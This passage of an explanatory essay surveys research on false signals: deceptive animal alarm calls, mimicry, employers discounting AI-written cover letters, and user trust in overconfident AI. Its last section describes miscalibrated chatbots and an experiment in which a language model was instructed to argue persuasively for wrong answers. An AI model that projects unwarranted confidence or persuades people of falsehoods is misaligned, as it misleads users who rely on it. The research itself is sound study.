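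### Monkeys competing for food

Tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina's Iguazú National Park give a call known as a hiccup when they see a wild cat or a snake. Low-ranking monkeys also give it when a dominant monkey is guarding food, and the others often run up into the trees and leave the food to the caller. The primatologist Brandon Wheeler created such contests by hanging platforms of banana pieces from branches. In a 2010 study, he found that listeners ignored 70.5% of the hiccups they heard there, but far fewer of those given away from contested food. The difference was mostly that they fled less often during the contests. They still stopped to look around about as often as usual, which takes little effort and doesn't require leaving the food.

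The monkeys might hear a difference between false hiccups and real ones, or they might respond to the situation. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt tested both explanations in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (2012). They measured 28 acoustic features of hiccups from 163 bouts of calling, each prompted by a predator (usually a model), an attack from another monkey or nothing visible. A statistical procedure sorted the calls by cause correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Once they allowed for differences between individual callers, it did no better than guessing.

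They then played hiccups to 24 monkeys that were not competing for food. Ten of the 12 that heard a call prompted by a predator fled or looked around, as did 11 of the 12 that heard a false alarm. Seven monkeys fled from the false alarms and only two from the real ones. Monkeys that could tell the calls apart by sound would be expected to do the opposite, though the difference could be due to chance. Monkeys mostly ignored this kind of false alarm beside the bananas but reacted to it elsewhere, so the situation explains the discount better than the sound does.

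Wheeler and Hammerschmidt are cautious about calling this counterdeception, a term for behaviour that makes another animal's deception less successful. A monkey that stays beside the bananas may doubt the call, or it may believe the call as much as ever but stay to avoid losing the bananas. They would call the second case "counterdistractive" instead.

The alarm example shows how the second explanation could work. In that example, fleeing from a real predator saves an animal 4 after subtracting a lost meal worth 1. If the meal is worth 2, the saving falls to 3, and the response threshold, the highest false-alarm rate at which fleeing is worthwhile, drops from 0.44 to 0.17. If the actual false-alarm rate is 0.3, an animal should flee from a call when eating ordinary food but ignore the same call when eating the better food, even though it puts the probability of a predator at 0.27 both times.

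Wheeler and Hammerschmidt suggest a test using the capuchins' other alarm call, a bark that warns of birds of prey and that the monkeys don't seem to use deceptively. If capuchins also ignored barks more often during contested feeding, the value of the food would be the more likely explanation.

All the playbacks were done away from contested food, so they don't show how listeners respond when a monkey beside a platform calls because it has seen a real ocelot. Listeners that ignored false hiccups there would probably ignore many honest ones too, since the two sound alike. That matters because low-ranking monkeys, which give most of the false alarms, were also often among the first to notice the researchers' model predators.

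Golden snub-nosed monkeys in China do not show the capuchins' pattern. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, filmed 200 feeding sessions of a wild band that people regularly fed. They analysed 7,772 alarm calls and classed 3,915 as deceptive because they could find no threat, attack or earlier call that explained them. Only 221 calls were responses to a possible threat, about one for every 18 deceptive calls. Monkeys gave deceptive calls more often when competition was stronger, such as in winter, in bad weather and at the start of a meal.

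If the monkeys discounted calls as capuchins do, they should have responded less at those times, but they responded more. They fled about as often as at other times, so the extra responses were probably alarm calls of their own. They also responded no less to adult females than to males, though the females gave more deceptive calls. Wang and colleagues conclude that the evidence of counter-strategies is insufficient.

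One result does look like discounting, because the monkeys were more likely to flee when more time had passed since the last deceptive call. Babblers similarly responded less to an alarm they had just heard twice. However, the monkey study had no playbacks, and Wang and colleagues concede that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress in a crowd. In that case, many of the 3,915 calls were not deceptive, and the monkeys had less reason to discount them.

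### Which callers lose credibility?

Some animals respond less to one caller than to another. Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019), in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, tested eight wild magpies in Western Australia, each from a different group. Each bird heard alarm calls from two members of its group. They repeated each call eight times, half a minute apart, and pulled a rubber snake through the grass during one of the two sequences.

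With a snake in view, the magpies spent 72% of the 30 seconds after the first call on the lookout, and 56% after the eighth. Without a snake, the figure fell from 59% to 9%. Ten minutes after the second sequence, each magpie heard one more call from each groupmate, with no snake present. The birds spent more time on the lookout after the call that had previously come with a snake, but they did not completely ignore the other one. The study used only one recording of each caller, so the magpies may have learned to distrust a particular sound without connecting it to the bird that made it.

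Vervet monkeys sometimes apply what they learn about one call to another call from the same monkey. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, describe their earlier experiments on this. They repeatedly played one monkey's leopard alarm to another when no leopard was nearby, until the listener stopped responding. The listener still responded strongly to the same caller's eagle alarm. But vervets also have two calls for meeting a neighbouring group, a long trill called a "wrr" and a harsher "chutter" that they often give when the meeting turns aggressive. A listener that had stopped responding to one monkey's wrr also responded little to the same monkey's chutter, though the two sound different.

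The vervets had therefore learned that this caller was unreliable about neighbours, not just that one of its calls was unreliable. A drongo can regain babblers' attention by changing calls, but a deceptive vervet could not do so by switching between its two calls about neighbours. It could still switch from leopard alarms to eagle alarms.

Cheney and Seyfarth made individual vervets seem unreliable by playing recordings of their calls at the wrong time, and listeners responded less to those vervets' calls as a result. The experiment therefore shows that an honest animal can lose credibility when something else produces false signals in its voice. It doesn't show how long this lasts or whether it harms the caller.

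Siberian jays, which live in small groups, judge a warning call by whether they have lived with the caller. Neighbours who intrude to get food sometimes give the call for a perched hawk when there is no hawk. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recordings of this call to breeding birds in northern Sweden that were feeding alone on pig fat. The recorded callers were birds that had lived in the listener's group two to five years earlier, current neighbours, or strangers from at least 6 km away.

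| Caller | Average time before leaving the food (seconds) | Average time before returning (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 45 | 68 |
| Former group member | 0.3 | 437 |
| Stranger (first experiment) | 9 | 184 |
| Neighbour | 20 | 193 |
| Stranger (second experiment) | 15 | 132 |

The jays left almost at once when they heard a former group member. They responded much more weakly to neighbours and strangers, with no clear difference between the two. Jays know their neighbours well and meet them about once a day, so familiarity alone doesn't make a jay trust a caller. Neither kinship nor the length of time the birds had lived together made a clear difference, though only 12 birds took part in that experiment.

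The jays still responded somewhat to calls from neighbours and strangers, leaving the food sooner than birds that heard no call. The researchers measured those birds two or three years later, so the comparison is rough. False hawk calls occur about every fifth day, whereas a jay encounters a perched hawk only about once every eight and a half months, so there are roughly fifty false calls for each hawk. Fleeing from every neighbour's call would therefore be worthwhile only if escaping a hawk were worth more than fifty interrupted meals.

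The jays' response to strangers is better evidence that they also discount honest callers. The strangers lived too far away to have deceived the listener, yet it trusted them no more than it trusted neighbours. Other birds' deception may therefore have made jays distrust strangers too. But jays might distrust any bird they haven't lived with, whether or not such birds deceive. Cunha and Griesser also found that the calls of former group members sound more alike, so the jays may simply respond more to calls that resemble their own.

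A jay's response also depends on which birds it is with. In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding with juveniles left immediately when they heard a stranger's hawk call. Cunha and Griesser think this helps the young learn what the call means.

Some animals don't seem to penalise false alarms at all. Meise, Franks and Bro-Jørgensen (2018), in *Multiple adaptive and non-adaptive processes determine responsiveness to heterospecific alarm calls*, studied 12 plant-eating species in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve, from gazelles to giraffes. They first showed the animals life-size photographs of predators to find out which species called at which predators. A small gazelle might call at a jackal, for example, which is little threat to a buffalo. The researchers could then estimate how often each species' alarms would be irrelevant to each of the others, and how often it would fail to call at a predator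 that was dangerous to them.

They then played alarm calls in more than 2,400 trials. On all six measures, including how likely listeners were to react and how long they stopped feeding, listeners responded as strongly to species whose calls were often irrelevant as to other species. On one measure, the number of times they raised their heads, they responded more strongly to species that called more reliably when there was danger. The irrelevant alarms were honest, so the study doesn't show how the animals would treat cheats. But a grazing animal loses very little by looking up, so it should keep responding even when many alarms are false.

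The playbacks show that animals respond less to some signals, and the vervet and jay experiments show that callers that have not lied can also lose trust. None of these studies measured what a caller loses when others don't believe it. A disbelieved jay might lose help in driving off a hawk, and a disbelieved vervet might lose a relative to a leopard, but a caller whose listeners are rivals may lose nothing.

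### Harmless animals in warning colours

Mimicry gives clearer evidence of harm because the receiver either eats the signaller or leaves it alone. Many insects that sting or taste bad have bright colours that predators learn to avoid. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species copies the colours of a defended one, called the model. If predators meet enough mimics, they may start attacking anything with those colours, including the models.

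In *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022) cite seven studies as evidence that predators attack more models (the defended prey that mimics resemble) when mimics are more common. They also put out 4,800 mealworms in 12 city parks in Nanning, China, and Kyoto, Japan. They injected some mealworms with bitter quinine and others with water, and tied both kinds to squares of the same colour. The share of harmless mealworms varied by park, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

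Birds most often tasted and rejected mealworms when 40% or 60% of the mealworms were harmless. A bird is least sure whether its prey is bitter when about half the prey are harmless. When nearly all the mealworms were bitter or nearly all were harmless, colour was a good enough guide, and the birds tasted and rejected fewer.

Receivers that can check a signal directly don't need to rely on it, but here checking can harm the honest signaller. Birds that rejected a mealworm had typically punctured it, pulled off its head or eaten part of it. Real warning-coloured insects often have tougher bodies than mealworms and may survive being tasted. Because He and colleagues didn't record defended and harmless prey separately, their results show that birds stop relying on the colour, but not how many more defended mealworms died because of the mimics.

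Many earlier experiments also varied the proportion of mimics while keeping the total number of prey the same, so adding mimics meant removing models. Either change could have caused the extra attacks. He et al. kept the total fixed too, at ten mealworms in each cluster. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, a computer simulation, found that protection depended on the number of models, not the ratio of mimics to models, and that mimics often do no harm to their models.

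A recent experiment with lizards partly avoids this problem. In *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, Wagner, Kraker and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless Mediterranean ant that walks on the trails of foul-tasting ants and has similar red and black markings. They let 25 hungry Italian wall lizards into an arena with eight bowls of three ants each, four with the foul-tasting ants and four with harmless ants. The lizards ate 1.8 times as many harmless ants as foul-tasting ones.

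Wagner and colleagues then compared two of the bowls of models, one next to the harmless mimics and one further away. Both held the same number of models, but the lizards ate 1.4 times as many of these honest ants from the bowl next to the mimics, which had the same markings but tasted better. The researchers repeatedly saw lizards that had learned to avoid the models eat a few mimics and then hurriedly eat one or two models without examining them.

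Position could explain part of the difference. When the researchers filled every bowl with harmless ants, the lizards still ate somewhat more from the nearer bowl, although this could have been chance. The comparison also included only lizards that had eaten at least one mimic from the two bowls next to it, and these may have been the hungrier ones. The lizards had not eaten for ten days, which would make any animal less choosy.

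Experiments with mimics that are themselves mildly unpleasant have given mixed results. Science News' *Rethinking Bad Taste* describes one in which the biologist Michael Speed and colleagues offered garden birds artificial prey made of dough. When very nasty prey and half-nasty look-alikes were equally common, birds attacked the very nasty prey more than they attacked equally nasty prey without a look-alike. But this happened only during one period of the study, and the results depended on which birds turned up.

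In *The Relationship between Sympatric Defended Species Depends upon Predators' Discriminatory Behaviour*, one group of birds met mildly and moderately defended prey that looked alike, while another group could tell the two apart by sight. Both groups ate similar numbers of the moderately defended prey, but with only 20 birds, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The harm to models also depends on how common mimics are. Suppose a lizard loses 3 points by eating a foul-tasting ant and gains 1 by eating a harmless one. A lizard that knew the proportions should avoid all ants with the shared markings until three quarters of them were harmless. Below that level, models would lose ants only to lizards that were still learning or hungry enough to take the risk. In the experiment, mimics were as common as models, but in nature there are only about 2.4 mimics for every 100 models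 on the trails they share. A wild lizard is therefore much more likely to have a bad experience with these markings than a good one, and the models probably lose far less than they did in the laboratory.

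## What did able job applicants lose when AI could write anyone's cover letter?

Field studies show that animals discount signals, but they seldom measure what honest senders lose as a result. Job applications provide better data on that loss. Until late 2022, writing a tailored cover letter took some effort, and applicants who sent one stood out. Then language models such as ChatGPT made it possible to produce such letters with almost no effort, and employers had no reliable way to tell who had written their own.

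An able applicant who uses AI to help word a letter misleads nobody about their ability, and an employer may welcome the clearer letter. But careful and careless applicants can now send much the same letter, so the employer faces the same problem as an animal that can't tell an honest caller from a cheat.

### Why a tailored letter was a signal

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers around the world bid for them. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal, in effect a cover letter. The employer also sees the applicant's country, ratings and past reviews. The data covered about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 and the 2.7 million applications they attracted between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert compared applications from before and after ChatGPT's release on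 30 November 2022.

Galdin and Silbert measured how far each proposal was tailored to its job by having a language model score it from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five were specific to the job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal, and four were generic, such as clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific criteria counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost a copy of another by the same worker. The highest possible total was 18.

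Like schooling in Spence's job market model, tailoring could show ability because it was easier for able workers. On Freelancer.com, it took time and attention to read a job post and answer it. Galdin and Silbert estimated this effort from the time between a worker's first click on a post and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half. The same worker's applications scored higher on tailoring when the worker spent longer on them. Among workers hired before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Effort accounted for much of that link, which shrank by about 41% after controlling for time spent.

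Employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent on a letter, but they acted as though they could judge it from the tailoring. Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation more tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. The generic criteria made no detectable difference by themselves. That makes sense if employers were looking for effort, because a worker could polish one letter and send it to a hundred employers.

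### How far employers discounted the letters

In applications from late March 2024 onwards, one standard deviation more tailoring appealed to employers only as much as a $15 lower bid. The average tailoring score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and scores were more spread out than before. But a high score no longer predicted a five-star job, and among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the ones workers spent longer on scored lower. Employers still favored tailored letters even though tailoring no longer seemed to indicate how good the work would be. They may not yet have fully discounted it, although the ratings cover only the workers they hired.

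*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) looked more closely at that tool, which Freelancer.com launched without warning on 19 April 2023. With one click, it wrote a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The paper used a simpler measure of tailoring, how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, in 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. The workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most from the tool.

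Before the AI tool launched, applicants with more tailored cover letters were more likely to get a callback (a private message from the employer). After the launch, this link weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change came within the first month and lasted until the data ended in September, although workers used the tool for only 17% of letters.

Applicants who didn't use the tool lost credibility too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. This is the closest these studies come to measuring how much one group's easily produced letters hurt another group. The measure is imperfect because workers may have written some of the "unassisted" letters with ChatGPT or GPT-4 elsewhere, without the researchers knowing. The larger drop for letters written with the tool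 suggests that employers could recognise some of them.

Employers who had hired on the website before reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, while employers new to it reduced that weight by 28.5%. Cui and colleagues think experienced employers noticed the change more because they remembered what applications used to look like. Few of them could have learned from a bad hire, since most employers there hire for a single job. In the Paris experiment on reputation, by contrast, receivers grew cautious mainly after a liar had deceived them.

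### Who pays when letters mean nothing?

These observations show that employers responded less to letters, but not which workers lost jobs as a result. To study that, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from data collected before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information, so that employers could judge applicants only by their bids and profiles.

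Compared with the earlier market, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. Workers' total gains fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent any time on letters. Employers' gains rose by less than 1%, and the combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1%.

The effect on a worker also depended on what the job cost that worker to do, in time and forgone work:

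| Worker | Change in hiring rate |
|---|---|
| Top fifth of ability, lowest fifth of costs | −15% |
| Top fifth of ability, highest fifth of costs | −24% |
| Bottom fifth of ability, lowest fifth of costs | +14% |
| Bottom fifth of ability, highest fifth of costs | +39% |

Able workers in this market tended to have somewhat higher costs, perhaps because they had better-paid work to turn to. When letters no longer distinguished them, employers chose more by price, and able workers with high costs could not cut their bids far enough to compete. Their profiles were little help, since country, reputation and speed of applying explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

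Employers avoid the loss because lower pay makes up for weaker workers. Suppose an able worker's result is worth $200 to an employer and the job costs that worker $120. A less able worker's result is worth $170 and the job costs that worker $95. There are so many less able workers that competition pushes their bids down to $95, so an employer who hires one gains $75.

If letters show who is able, the able worker can win by bidding just under $125, because the employer still gains a little over $75. The worker keeps almost $5. If letters show nothing, the $95 bid wins. The employer still gains $75, but the able worker loses the job and the $5. The able worker bears the loss of the extra value they would have created because they had been collecting it. In the alarm example, by contrast, receivers bear much of the loss because they pay no price that could fall when calls become less reliable.

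The simulation treats letters as worthless, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It also leaves out anything else AI might change, such as how well people code, and assumes that employers don't treat a high bid as a sign of ability. The average winning bid in the real data fell by nearly 5% between the two periods, much as in the simulation. But applications per job more than doubled, which could have lowered bids without any change in what letters conveyed. Cui and colleagues found no change in bids or pay in the first five months after the website's tool appeared.

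### Can AI make a signal clearer?

A tool that improves everyone's letters doesn't necessarily make them less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a letter's quality as the sum of the sender's expertise, effort, luck and, when AI is available, a boost that varies from sender to sender. In their model, the effect on how informative letters are depends on whether experts get a bigger boost than other people.

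In one of their examples, expertise and luck each have a variance of 1, and the boost from AI has a variance of 2. Without AI, letters explain half of the variation in expertise. With AI, they explain only a quarter if the boost is unrelated to expertise. But if the boost's correlation with expertise is above about 0.44, they explain more than half, because the boost then widens the gap between experts and others relative to the effect of luck. AI can therefore make letters more informative only if luck already affected them.

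Cowgill and colleagues then ran experiments in 2023 on hiring and start-up investment, in which 343 people wrote pitches and 801 judged them. Each writer had experience in one of two fields, such as data science or management consulting, but wrote pitches for both, first without ChatGPT and then with permission to use it. The judges, who had hired or invested in the field, knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT and estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in that field.

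ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. Judges rated pitches written with ChatGPT higher for quality, but on average they put the chance that the writer was an expert at 45% with or without it. They had correctly discounted the average boost, as receivers can with any predictable exaggeration, but they could not discount each writer's own boost, which was slightly larger for non-experts in this experiment.

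The 4% to 9% can't be compared with the 52% on Freelancer.com, which measures how employers respond to tailoring, not how often they are wrong. There are also reasons to expect a small effect in the experiment. The judges learned little even from pitches written without AI. Their average squared error on those was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. They were also told which pitches came from AI, whereas employers on Freelancer.com had to guess.

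*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* also reports that ChatGPT helped one group, writers from countries where English is not the main language. It improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', and one measure of judges' errors fell by about a sixth. The same measure rose by almost a fifth for writers from English-speaking countries. A likely reason for the improvement is that someone who has worked in education for years knows the English names of its software and problems, and can direct ChatGPT even with limited general English. But the judges' uncertainty, a second measure, rose by about 1% for writers from non-English-speaking countries and 5% for the others. That difference was not statistically significant, so the finding needs repeating.

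### What if recruiters knew who had used AI?

Two experiments by economists at Tilburg University used fuller letters and professional recruiters. In the first, reported in *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues gave 137 Dutch university students who were looking for work an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT. Recruiters at the companies marked the letters without knowing there were two groups.

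Letters written with ChatGPT scored more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and weaker applicants improved most. But recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the applicants who used it. ChatGPT improved the standard parts of the letter, such as the opening and closing, but recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT to strengthen that part, and it didn't help. They used the free version from spring 2024, so today's models might do better, and recruiters would then lose the part of the letter that still helped them tell applicants apart.

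In the second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at telling whether a writer had used ChatGPT. Some recruiters learned which letters ChatGPT had helped to write, while others learned only that it had helped with some. Knowing which letters made no difference to the average mark, but recruiters who knew gave higher marks to strong letters written without AI and were more likely to invite their writers to an interview.

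Applicants who write well unaided lose out when recruiters can't tell whether a letter was written with AI. Using a model based on the experiments, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that the whole labour market loses up to 0.8%, because employers discount every letter and match people to jobs less well. Galdin and Silbert's estimate is close, at 1%, but the two models cover very different markets, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

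*AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch article by the same team, reports that nearly half of the recruiters favoured making applicants disclose their use of AI. Disclosure would help able writers only if employers could check it. Otherwise "I wrote this myself" is cheap talk, and every applicant has a reason to say it. The article suggests that firms could use software that detects AI text, but warns them against letting AI do the judging. When the team had ChatGPT mark the letters, it gave higher marks to those written with its help and selected more of those applicants for interview, so a firm that screened this way would put unaided writers at a further disadvantage.

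### What employers use instead

When letters become less informative, employers turn to signals that are harder to fake, such as work histories. After the AI tool arrived on Freelancer.com, the link between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which sums up past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. Employers still filled about the same share of jobs, and workers completed about the same share. Cui and colleagues suggest that reputation had partly replaced letters.

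Steady hiring doesn't show that the same people were getting the jobs, however. If profiles explain only 3% of the variation in ability, as Galdin and Silbert estimate, employers can fill as many posts as before while choosing less able workers. Work histories also don't help newcomers. Of the workers who applied for the coding jobs in Galdin and Silbert's data after ChatGPT's release, 84% had never won a job on the website. An able newcomer could once make up for this with a careful letter. People applying for their first job or for university are in a similar position, and they may lose more than the freelancers did.

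Other replacements take more of employers' money or time. The judges in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments said they would pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research when writers could use ChatGPT, though no money changed hands. Recruiters in a follow-up survey most often preferred interviews, but employers on a crowded website may not have time for them. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that these employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

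AI could make some of these checks cheaper. Wicker and colleagues describe a trial with more than 70,000 applicants in which humans made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were more likely to get an offer and to start the job. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could also hire people for short trial periods and judge them by their work. A newcomer with no reviews could show ability that way, but the employer would still need some reason to pick that person out of sixty applicants.

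## Do people learn to discount confident AI claims?

On Freelancer.com, people used AI to write to other people. When someone asks an AI system a question directly, the AI is the sender, and its tone is part of the message. The tone helps the user only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An overconfident AI may not be trying to mislead anyone, but its user, like an animal whose neighbours often give false alarms, receives an unreliable signal.

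Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 answers. A calibrated version labels 60 answers "sure", of which 57 are right, and 40 "unsure", of which 23 are right. Checking an answer costs the user $1 and always reveals an error, while acting on a wrong answer costs $10, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. That chance is 5% for the "sure" answers and 42.5% for the "unsure" ones, so the user checks only the "unsure" ones. Those checks cost $40 and the three errors among the "sure" answers cost $30, for a total of $70.

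Now suppose the AI gives the same answers but sounds sure every time. Each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the user's best option is to check everything, for a loss of 100. A user who trusts the confident tone and checks nothing loses 200.

If the AI sounds sure on even a tenth of the answers it should be unsure about, the user's loss rises from 70 to 83. If it does so on more than 23% of them, over a tenth of its "sure" answers are wrong, and the user should check every answer. The response threshold in the alarm example is also a tenth.

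Some chatbots have sounded sure nearly all the time. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT got 67% of its answers wrong, hedged only 7.5% of them and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge had fallen on a wrong answer, 64% of the unhedged answers would have been wrong. (The test predates current models.)

### Can people learn an AI's bias?

A user who finds out which answers were wrong may learn to read an overconfident AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this on 200 people, who each made 50 judgements. On each trial a participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour the AI thought had the most dots and how confident it was, from 0% to 100%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and learned the truth at once. In fact the colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could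 help. The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task:

| AI's confidence | Median when right | Median when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

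Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two quantities for each person. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The log odds of a probability are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. On this scale, a person's estimate of the AI's chance of being right is their baseline trust, b, plus the AI's stated confidence multiplied by their sensitivity to it, w. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's number at face value, someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a warning. Participants began with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so when the AI reported 50% confidence, they put its chance of being right at about 65%.

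After each trial the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = g − v, and the two quantities change in proportion to it:

new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w may differ after right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, α_b was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one, while α_w was 0.05 after a wrong answer and 0.55 after a right one. Suppose a participant starts with b = 0.6 and w = 0.7. If the AI says it is 90% sure, the participant believes it has an 89% chance of being right. If the AI turns out to be wrong, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.60, and the participant will give the next 90% claim only an 82% chance. Confident errors mostly lowered baseline trust, while confident successes mostly led people to give the score more weight. By the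 end, average baseline trust in the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, so participants took a report of 50% to mean a 13% chance of being right.

Participants found the reversed AI much harder to learn. In that group, 44% were still below 60% accuracy over the last twenty trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. The sensitivity of these non-learners had dropped to 0.01, so they gave the AI's confidence almost no weight. Those who learned had a sensitivity of −2.15 and bet against the AI when it sounded sure. The non-learners effectively treated the AI's confidence as babbling, even though it was highly informative.

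The experiment shows that people can subtract a predictable bias, much as investors subtract managers' expected exaggeration. But the AI's overconfidence in this experiment was unusually easy to correct. Li and Steyvers raised its confidence scores by the same amount (in log-odds) whether it was right or wrong, so its answers were almost always right when it reported 88% and almost always wrong when it reported 50%. A perfect observer would have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Practice would not help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the AI sounded equally sure of both. Participants also received feedback 50 times within about nine minutes, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or never.

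### What happens without feedback?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on AI advisers. Two of them compared people who found out the right answers with people who didn't, either directly or across experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in conversations of up to five minutes.

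The adviser was a language model with instructions to argue for a particular answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. Over the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer:

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback? | Switched after four right answers | After two right, two wrong | After four wrong |
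|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4 | One the participant was confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

With feedback, people followed a good adviser far more often than a bad one. Without it, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.)

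The third experiment is the hardest test, because participants were on average 95% confident in a correct answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Two thirds of those who had seen the adviser give four right answers abandoned their own answer. Liars in the Paris experiment on reputation also gave accurate advice before misleading people. Feedback therefore protected people from an adviser that was consistently wrong, but made them vulnerable to one that started out right.

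Feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, 61% switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong all four times, compared with about 40% expected from random switching.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, participants took advice from either an AI or another participant without knowing which, though nearly all of those with an AI guessed correctly afterwards. At the first disagreement, 83% of those advised by an AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human. In the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, the switching rate stayed about the same from one conversation to the next. The evidence that trust can't also be gained is weaker, because in the first experiment agreement with an adviser that was always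 right rose from 80% on the first question to 95% on the fourth, though these percentages are based on small numbers.

In the first four questions of the third experiment, the AI persuaded people who got no feedback 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. But those who resisted a false claim were no warier of the next claim. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

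How well participants resisted false claims also depended on what they already believed. Across all four experiments, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones among participants who were 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive among those who were 50% confident. People mostly ask an AI about things they don't know, so they are less able to resist false claims on the questions they usually ask.

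The experiments were short and didn't reward accuracy, and students took part in the first three. The adviser was also told to persuade, unlike most assistants. The results aren't necessarily too pessimistic, though, because an AI might argue better for a mistake it makes by accident than for one it is told to defend.

A longer series of errors had little effect on trust in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026). The researchers showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and had sound explanations, and 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. The paper describes no feedback to participants on which answers were wrong.

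Participants said they had judged about 65% of the answers by the explanation. For those answers, average trust was 4.53 when the answer was wrong and 4.59 when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. For the roughly one-fifth of answers where they relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On the hardest questions, participants trusted misleading explanations slightly more than sound ones.

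Over the 40 questions, average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. Fan and colleagues also report a steeper fall after runs of errors that participants had detected, from 4.1 after one to about 2 after ten. But they counted an error as detected if the participant had rated it 3 or lower. Someone who gives ten low ratings in a row probably tends to give low ratings, so the steeper fall may be weak evidence of learning.

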